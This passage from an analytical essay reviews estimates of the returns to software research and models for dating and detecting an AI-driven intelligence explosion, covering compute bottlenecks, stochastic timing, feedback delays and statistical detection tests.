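If research input in a field grows by 20% a year and software quality by 30%, r is 30/20, or 1.5. The forecaster needs only these two growth rates and doesn't have to know λ or β. But the formula holds only if growth was steady, and the forecaster has to decide what counts as research input.

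### Early estimates

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared ways of estimating r and applied them to several fields. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its quality by how much less computation it needed to play equally well, and research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. From 255 measurements of quality, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the error is too large to rule out a value above it.

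For chess, the shortcut gives an r nearly three times the careful estimate. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its research input by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives 2.4. The shortcut assumes steady growth, which Stockfish didn't have. Under the fitted exponents (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48), input growth of 23% a year can't sustain progress of 55% a year, and the pace of progress should have been falling by about 17% a year.

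For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress over several years. They approximated research input by the number of distinct authors publishing in each field.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
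| Solvers for logical formulas | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Each interval comes from updating a prior on a single observation. The prior put r between 0.027 and 37.5 with 90% probability, a more than thousandfold range, and updating on one growth rate narrowed it to between threefold and thirteenfold. Part of this narrowing comes from the prior. Erdil and colleagues chose it so that steady exponential growth in both inputs and outputs would be typical, and they note that slow progress then tends to count as evidence of low r. They also warn that one observation can't test whether the model fits, and that the intervals have little value if it doesn't.

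Only the interval for logical solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest measurement. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for algorithms from the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

Epoch AI, where this work was done, summarized it in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which gives the chess estimate the most weight. It concludes that r could well exceed 1 in software, but that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. The following year, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) took a more confident view of the empirical evidence, arguing that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

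### Two answers from Ho and Whitfill

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill revisited the question in 2025 and included language models this time. They measured research input by the number of published papers, although Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of distinct authors. As before, the output data for each field was a single average growth rate.

The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues list wide 90% credible intervals: 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning, and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, so the other two are compatible with either acceleration or fading growth.

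Papers are a poor measure of what goes on inside an AI company, so Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured research input as a weighted average of experimental compute and staff:

r = g_A / (γ × g_K + (1 − γ) × g_L)

Here γ is the percentage by which research input rises when experimental compute rises by 1%. If a company spends efficiently, γ equals compute's share of the research budget. In 2024, OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. A broader accounting that includes stock compensation gives about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill took the average, 0.67.

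They put OpenAI's compute growth at 1.3 a year and its staff growth at 0.85. These are continuous rates, under which a quantity growing at 1.1 a year triples annually. Their figure for software progress was 1.1. The result is

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is close enough to 1 that small changes in the inputs could put it on either side. But the calculation credits research with the benefits of growth in both labour and compute, while in a software-driven explosion only labour would grow quickly. Suppose that the two combine in the form economists call Cobb–Douglas, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). If AI supplies labour in proportion to A and experimental compute stays fixed, research input grows only as fast as A^(1−γ). The condition for acceleration becomes

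(1 − γ) × r > 1

With γ at 0.67, the left-hand side is about 0.32. The same adjustment reduces the central estimates based on papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and the top of the language-model interval from 3.2 to about 1.1. Anyone who cites the original estimates as evidence for an explosion is therefore assuming that fixed experimental compute would not hold automated researchers back in this way.

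The uncertain budget share matters little, because progress fades whether the share is 59% (an adjusted result of 0.40) or 75% (0.23). The rate of software progress matters far more. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed the estimates and put progress at about tenfold a year once training after the initial phase is included, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows the formula's results for these values, with the growth of compute and staff unchanged.

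| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Adjusted for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Raising the estimate of annual progress from threefold to tenfold doubles r, which is enough to change the conclusion about whether self-improvement would accelerate if compute doesn't limit research. With the adjustment for compute, progress would have to be more than thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold. These figures also combine a recent rate of progress with input growth from a slightly earlier period, and Ho is unsure whether progress was already that fast then.

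### Can labour replace experimental compute?

The adjustment assumes a particular relationship between labour and compute. Better researchers might need fewer experiments because they design them more carefully, or every promising idea might need a large test run, however skilled the researcher. Economists measure how easily one input can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is high when replacement is easy. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per worker.

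*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion would require in each case if AI could do all the cognitive work and experimental compute stayed fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (labour can replace compute) | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
| Below 1 (labour needs compute) | β < 0 |

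The last condition is very hard to meet. A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as software improves, so a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible. The value of r therefore matters only if σ is at least 1.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The ratio rose steeply, giving an estimate of 2.58 for σ. This suggests that labour can replace compute quite easily.

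Their second version assumes that an experiment is useful only if its size is some fixed fraction of the largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

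The two versions give different results because they measure the price of research differently. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. Throughout this period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Under the first measure, this looks like substitution toward a cheaper input, while under the second it looks like companies were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

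The data can't show which version is right, and the second has especially weak support. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. The number of frontier experiments a company could run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so this assumption makes that number constant. Research compute therefore adds no information beyond training compute, and the regression can detect only whether staff numbers moved with relative prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

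A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example, corresponding to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Years of progress could fit into months before the lack of compute stopped further acceleration. Most people would call that an intelligence explosion, even though it could fail a test for explosive growth in the mathematical sense.

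### What the records cannot separate

Some of these quantities would be hard to identify even with long and accurate records, partly because research inputs and outputs tend to rise together. For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the logarithms of productivity and the number of researchers. When λ and β are estimated separately, this correlation multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − 0.974², or about 0.05, so the 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations.

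The ratio r is easier to estimate, and Erdil and colleagues put it at about 0.25 for the whole economy. But their estimate assumes that research affects productivity. The data alone couldn't rule out a λ of zero, under which extra researchers make no difference.

The separate exponents matter because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while ε = λ − β determines how strongly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and ε is 0.39. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill regard as unrealistic. With the same r, ε falls to 0.28 if λ is 1 and to 0.14 if λ is 0.5.

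| λ | β | r | Doublings of software quality before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 8.5 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 24 |

All three rows fit a record of steady growth equally well, because such a record determines only the ratio. Any date calculated from r therefore also requires an assumption about λ. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that data might answer a yes-or-no question without showing how fast an explosion would be.

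Training compute creates a similar problem. Ho discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trends to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude.

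If this pattern holds, companies could have measured rapid software progress just by using the same few inventions at ever larger scale. The usual method would attribute those gains to research effort and so overestimate r for a period when training compute stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute.

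They also point out another possible explanation. Companies expected their compute to grow, so they had good reason to look for inventions that worked best at large scale. If compute were fixed, automated researchers might look for a different kind of invention and find plenty. The historical record fits both explanations, because it contains no long period in which a leading company did intensive research without expecting more compute.

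Deciding which research counts as part of a field is another source of error. Language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision, and OpenAI has drawn on academic research that doesn't appear in its budget. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower g_F and raise r. In this respect, the estimate based on OpenAI may be too low.

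The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Companies may hire more people because a field has become promising, in which case some of the link between research and progress exists because promise attracts research. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that affects progress only through research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for chess but didn't find any they trusted.

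Finally, the increase in research labour could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The idea production function doesn't limit how much of this labour can work in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of software limits how much new labour can contribute. This version gives more plausible results but is harder to estimate.

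### A threshold for partly automated research

The estimates so far ask whether progress would accelerate after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues developed a test that also applies while people still do part of the work, and it is the basis for Chan and colleagues' judgement that AI research had not yet reached the threshold. The test multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research effort
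- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more staff or compute. In the simple model of full automation, research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the test becomes r > 1.

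Cunningham and colleagues estimated the returns to research effort by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of staff and experimental compute. They assumed that all three triple every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and defined one index point as a rise of one in the logarithm of capability. On this scale, the last quantity is about 6.5. The threshold for the remaining one is therefore 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

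To see how close companies were, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

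Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. People's productivity is also only part of research effort, which includes compute. On the other hand, the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current value.

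The returns to research effort are at least as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the estimate of these returns rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such coding has become a large part of research spending, research input is growing much faster than threefold a year, and the threshold should be higher. With the values that Cunningham and colleagues chose, it is reasonable to conclude that self-improvement would not yet accelerate, but a plausible change to one of those values reverses the conclusion.

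In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They conclude that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Passing the threshold might also produce only a temporary acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress could speed up for a while and then stall because the other process had not improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

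METR has some direct evidence on how quickly such gains run out. It had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence about how other systems would do. Still, it suggests that spending more on AI labour was not yet a good substitute for spending on people.

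### False precision

An interval such as 0.727 to 2.094 has three decimal places, although the output data behind it consist of one average growth rate. Forecasts that build on r can add to this false precision. One could object that Davidson and Houlden's 2025 takeoff model, which estimates how fast and how large a software explosion would be, turns rough guesses about r and other inputs into results that look like measurements.

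The objection is serious because the choice of model can matter more than the uncertainty within a model. If the posterior behind that interval is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the probability that r exceeds 1 is about 74%. If fixed experimental compute cuts r to a third of its value, the probability falls to about 0.3%. A forecaster who weights the two cases equally gets 37%, but that figure comes almost entirely from the choice of weights.

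A modeller can reply that people who refuse to use numbers still have to make decisions, and that they rely intuitively on the same guesses in a form nobody can check. Writing down the model at least shows which guesses matter. For example, in Ho and Whitfill's second method, the budget share hardly affects r, while the rate of software progress and the role of compute can change the answer completely.

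This is a good reason to build the model, but a weaker reason to quote its final probability. Reporting the result separately for each assumption about compute would be more informative, because readers could see that the disagreement is mostly about σ. Averaging the results hides this, just as averaging over Davidson's definitions of a trial hid how much the forecast depended on the definition chosen.

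### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much software progress each team makes. Random assignment would break the link between compute and progress that makes the historical data hard to interpret. They also want to measure how often ideas that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small tests are reliable, automated researchers could make do with little compute.

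Another experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion might be less likely, because automated researchers might struggle to find new data as quickly as new algorithms. But AI systems can filter data, generate new problems and build training environments, so people could still disagree about how much this result lowers the chance of an explosion.

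Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomise both labour and compute, which would be expensive. The experiment would cost less with AI agents in place of human researchers. Companies could also take the even cheaper step of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

Answers to such questions would be useful, but we can't learn much about very large changes from small ones. The table gives the resulting multiple of research input for two possible values of σ, with equal weight on labour and compute and with compute held fixed.

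| Labour multiplied by | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| Any number, however large | No limit | 32 |

An experiment that doubled the number of researchers would have to distinguish a gain of 41% from one of 40%. No manager could estimate such a small difference, and even a large randomised trial would probably fail to measure it. A hundredfold increase would make the difference fairly easy to see. No company can hire a hundred times as many researchers for an experiment, but one could run a hundred times as many AI agents if they were good enough to stand in for researchers.

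However, until AI can do every part of the work, the returns to extra agents may fall because the agents lack some skill, even if compute is plentiful. Companies could partly separate the effects of missing skills and scarce compute by varying the number of agents and the amount of compute independently, and repeating the experiment with each new generation of models.

Simple accounting data would help in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish a breakdown of their research spending, which Chan and colleagues also want, as well as how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research, the input that would grow fastest in an intelligence explosion.

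## Dating and detecting an explosion inside a known model

Even if the experiments confirm the feedback law and establish the exact value of r, forecasters still couldn't give an exact date for an explosion if progress depends on discoveries that come at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty this leaves, and how soon an observer could tell an explosion from steady growth.

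### Improvements that arrive at random

In Li and colleagues' model, software quality, A, grows in jumps rather than smoothly. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so if h is 1, every improvement doubles it. Improvements arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^ε, so when ε is positive, better software tends to bring the next improvement sooner. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good.

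The wait for each improvement follows an exponential distribution, so having waited a long time does not make the next improvement any more likely to happen tomorrow.

Let w be the expected wait for the next improvement. Each improvement multiplies the expected wait by q = (1 + h)^(−ε), which is below 1 when ε is positive. The time left until the explosion is the sum of all the waits:

T = w × (e₀ + q e₁ + q² e₂ + …)

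Each e is an independent exponential random variable with mean 1. The weights shrink geometrically, so the sum is finite, with mean w/(1 − q). If ε is zero or negative, the waits don't get shorter and the sum is infinite. The threshold therefore stays at r = 1, and randomness affects only the date. Li and colleagues proved that this is also true when the improvements vary in size.

The smooth law gives an explosion 16.65 months after AI takes over all the research, using the same illustrative values as in their comparison of growth curves (an ε of 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months). The random version gives a range of dates that depends heavily on the size of the improvements.

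| Each improvement multiplies quality by | Mean time to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

The date of an explosion is harder to predict when progress depends on a few breakthroughs than when it consists of many small steps, because over many steps the short and long waits mostly cancel out. With only a few breakthroughs, one long wait can delay the explosion, and a few short waits can bring it within a year. Improvements of varying size make the date even less predictable. Among all patterns with the same current rate of improvements and the same mean explosion time, equal steps give the narrowest spread of explosion dates.

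### Why the remaining time stays uncertain

In this model, the forecast's uncertainty spans fewer months as the explosion approaches, but it stays the same fraction of the time left.

After the next improvement, the first wait drops out of the sum and the remaining time is

wq × (e₁ + q e₂ + q² e₃ + …)

This is the original formula with wq in place of w. The random part has the same distribution as before, so the forecast has shrunk by the factor q. Between improvements, the forecast for the remaining time doesn't change, because under an exponential distribution the time already spent waiting is irrelevant.

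For improvements that double quality, w is the current expected doubling time. The expected time left is always 4.22w, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 2.15w and 7.10w. The explosion is therefore probably two to seven months away if doublings currently take a month on average, or two to seven weeks away if they take a week. In both cases, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected time left.

A forecaster who uses the model correctly will still have to keep changing the date, which critics could easily mistake for incompetence. With w at 4.5 months, the expected time left is 19.0 months. If two months pass without an improvement, it is still 19.0 months, so the expected date moves two months later. When an improvement arrives, the expected time left drops to 14.5 months and the date moves 4.5 months earlier.

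The result also affects how early people need to prepare. Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. Li and colleagues calculate that it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.59 months, which is 12 divided by 2.148. At their illustrative starting value of 4.5 months, the explosion has a 14% chance of coming within the year, so it would already be too late to meet the 95% target. A plan that depends on this model should therefore use the current doubling time as its trigger rather than a calendar date.

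### Uncertainty about r and the infinite mean

In practice, nobody knows the value of r. Li and colleagues combined the feedback law with a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of r, chosen to match Ho and Whitfill's credible interval for computer vision. They kept β at 1.01 and the initial doubling time at 4.5 months.

This distribution gives a probability of 0.743 that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the explosion is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten. The random timing of discoveries hardly ever causes such long waits. If r is known to be 1.386 and each improvement doubles quality, the chance of waiting more than five years is about one in 7,000.

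The mean wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain whenever r is above 1. The smooth law shows why. With an initial growth rate g, the explosion comes after T* = 1/(εg), so T* exceeds some long time t exactly when ε is between 0 and 1/(gt). If π(0) is the probability density of ε at zero, the probability of such a small ε is about π(0)/(gt). Dividing by the probability that ε is positive gives

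P(T* > t, given an explosion) ≈ π(0) / (g t × P(ε > 0)) = (8.67 months) / t

The mean waiting time is the area under this curve, and the area under 1/t grows without limit, though slowly. If a forecaster counts every wait longer than some horizon as ending there, the mean is finite, and each tenfold extension of the horizon adds about 20 months to it. Li and colleagues proved that the random model has the same tail for any distribution of ε whose density is continuous and positive at zero.

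The very long waits come from values of r barely above 1. A wait of more than ten years requires r to be below about 1.05, and progress would then accelerate so slowly that r might well fall below 1 again before anything dramatic happened. The infinite mean is therefore a poor reason to expect a long delay. Medians and percentiles are better to report because they don't depend on how the model behaves centuries from now.

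Even the median depends on how probable an explosion is. The median of the same distribution is 17 months if an explosion occurs, but about 27 months when the 25.7% chance of no explosion is included. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a software-driven explosion occurred in 49% of draws. With that probability, the median forecast would be "never", even if the median wait given an explosion were just as short.

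### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also designed a test that makes detection as easy as possible. An observer sees every improvement from the start and records the waits between them. After the n-th improvement, the observer must decide between two hypotheses, that improvements arrive at a constant average rate (the case r = 1) or that each improvement multiplies the rate by the same known factor, whose logarithm is ℓ = ε ln(1 + h). The observer also knows the initial rate and may err with probability at most 5% under either hypothesis.

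When ℓ is small, the number of improvements needed is approximately

n* ≈ (12 z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error probability. Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law.

The exponent comes from how evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two hypothetical rates differ by kℓ, and each wait provides evidence proportional to the square of that difference. Over the first n waits, the squares sum to about S = ℓ²n³/3, so later waits are far more informative than earlier ones.

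The constant comes from the logarithm of the ratio between the record's probability under acceleration and its probability under steady growth. This log ratio is roughly normally distributed with variance S, and its mean is S/2 if progress is accelerating and −S/2 if it is steady. An observer who decides by its sign is wrong 5% of the time when the mean is z = 1.645 standard deviations from zero. That requires S/2 = z√S, so √S = 2z. Substituting for S gives the law, ℓ²n³ = 12z².

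For improvements of 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372. The constant (12z²)^(1/3) is 3.19 and ℓ^(−2/3) is 8.98, so the formula gives 28.6 improvements. The exact calculation by Li and colleagues gives 30. The table compares the formula with their exact results for all four sizes, with the speed of progress shown relative to its initial value.

| Each improvement multiplies quality by | n* from the formula | Exact n* | Average time until decision | Speed of progress by then | Average time left (5th to 95th percentile) |
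|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 129 | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7× | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 1.1 | 29 | 30 | 11.4 months | 3.0× | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 17.3 months | 11× | 1.7 months (0.85 to 2.8) |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 24.9 months | 89× | 0.28 months (0.08 to 0.64) |

With 1% improvements, the observer can detect the acceleration while most of the time to the explosion remains. With improvements that double quality, software is already 512 times better when the test ends, and on average less than two months remain before the explosion. Chan and colleagues estimated that progress would become more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so on this calibration the observer would not reach a decision before then.

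No other statistic calculated from the same record can do better, including summaries such as the number of improvements per quarter. People with other information might do better. For example, a company that knew its software had become hundreds of times more efficient would be unlikely to wait for a ninth improvement before drawing conclusions.

### When the observer knows less

The observer in this test knows a lot, and anything it didn't know would delay its decision. If it didn't know the initial rate, it would have to estimate it from the same waits. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that this would require about 1.59 times as many improvements. For improvements of 10%, the observer would need about 48 instead of 30, and the average time left at the decision would fall from 5.6 months to just under 3.

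Not knowing the size of the acceleration is a bigger problem, because no fixed number of improvements can guarantee detection of every possible acceleration. As ℓ approaches zero, the waits under acceleration become statistically indistinguishable from those under steady growth. For any fixed number of improvements, there is an acceleration so slight that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects it only slightly more than 5% of the time.

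For example, with r at 1.01 instead of 1.39, the formula requires about 330 improvements of 10%, which would take about 14 years. A value of r still closer to 1 would require more. The observer can avoid the problem by choosing the smallest acceleration worth detecting and designing the test for that. This is sensible because nobody needs an urgent warning about an acceleration that would take decades to matter. But anyone who reports finding no acceleration should always state the smallest acceleration the test could have detected.

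The test also assumes that any acceleration begins with the first observation. In practice, someone monitoring for an explosion would have to allow for an unknown starting date and would want to test repeatedly. Repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every improvement raises the overall chance of a false alarm above 5%. The cube-root law doesn't account for the unknown starting date or the repeated testing.

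### What counts as an improvement

Both the forecast and the test depend on recognising an improvement. Li and colleagues use mathematics to illustrate why this is difficult. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced, in 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. A count of discoveries could be 722, 719 or 372, and none of these counts measures how much the results help anyone build better AI.

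Data on activity inside companies are no easier to interpret. OpenAI measured that coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026, but running time isn't research output. Nothing in such data corresponds directly to the step size h, which largely determines the width of the forecast.

An observer may see only model releases, each of which combines many improvements. The time between releases is then a sum of several waits and varies less than an exponential distribution implies. That would make the date more predictable than the model suggests for such large steps. However, companies also time their releases for commercial reasons unrelated to the underlying rate of discovery.

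The assumption that improvements arrive independently is also doubtful. A new training method may make a dozen other improvements possible within weeks, and a shortage of chips may delay many projects at once. A cluster of improvements late in a record would look like acceleration, and a forecaster who treated them as independent would overestimate the strength of the evidence. The model also leaves out setbacks and limits on computing power and data, and it keeps ε constant.

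Volcanologists have used the failure forecast method, which, like the feedback law, estimates a date from an accelerating series. Before some eruptions, small earthquakes become more and more frequent as the rock fails. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) describes how the method uses a relation between the rate of these earthquakes and their acceleration to estimate the date of the eruption.

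Forecasting eruptions from earthquake rates has a mixed record. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) found larger forecast errors in real data than in synthetic examples, especially close to the eruption. *Predictability of Volcano Eruption* tested a simpler rule that raised an alarm when the number of earthquakes passed a threshold. The volcano it studied erupted often enough for volcanologists to measure the rule's error rates. Alarms covering 20% of the time caught 65% of the eruptions, more than three times as many as random alarms would catch, but over 90% of the alarms were false.

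### Delays in the feedback loop

In the feedback law, better software speeds up research at once, but in reality a company has to train and deploy a new model before that model can do any research. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more.

Li and colleagues added a fixed delay D, so that today's research labour depends on the quality of software D months ago. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on today's quality. Writing B for A^β, the law becomes

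dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values from the period before. If those were finite, B can rise by only a finite amount, and the same argument applies to the next period. Software quality therefore never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r. The random version of the model doesn't explode either.

The delay removes the explosion time, but growth remains extremely fast. When r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in each period of length D. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once that pattern has set in, a total gain of a billion times becomes a billion billion times about six months later. That would easily satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

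Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reached the compatible conclusion that retraining would slow the process but not stop progress from accelerating. In the note's simulations, an explosion takes about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second, except with very extreme parameter values. Forethought calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods.

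Whether quality could still become infinite in such a model depends on whether the delay can shrink. The theoretical part of Forethought's note assumes that training runs get shorter as the explosion approaches. Ord treats the general case, using the term generation time for the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, from one AI system to a better successor. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

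- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains from the successive rounds add up to an infinite total.

A large gain per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the n-th round takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no finite explosion time, however much each round achieves. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and even gains of 1/n per round are enough for infinite growth. In the random model of Li and colleagues, the expected waits shrink geometrically, which is more than fast enough to make the expected total time finite.

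Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero in reality. A company may be able to redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better training run takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would soon run out unless the slower loops advanced too.

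If the generation time can't fall below some minimum and each round improves capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects growth to be exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It then accelerates as automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as the remaining improvements run out. A minimum of one week would still allow 52 rounds a year, and if each round doubled capability, a year of them would multiply it by more than four quadrillion.

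A forecaster who fitted a hyperbola to data from the accelerating phase would get a good fit but a false explosion time. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the growth looks like an approach to a singularity.

Ord concludes that, without a strong assumption about the form of the law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. They can still make one more or less probable. Ord suggests that leading companies report their generation times so that forecasters can see how far these have fallen and how close they are to a practical minimum.

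The choice of scale can also create an infinity that means little. Suppose A is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. If the system's reliability rises to 100% by some date, A becomes infinite on that date, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, because it could become infinite while a system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning, and without any sharp fall in generation times.

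### Warning signs without a growth law

If no growth law is trustworthy, a forecaster might look for signs that precede many kinds of sudden change. The best known is critical slowing down, in which some systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Their fluctuations then become larger (higher variance), and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation). Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for these signs in lakes, fisheries and ice-core records.

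Critical slowing down occurs only before transitions in which a gradual change weakens the forces that return the system to its usual state. A sudden external shock or a chance fluctuation can cause a transition without this warning.

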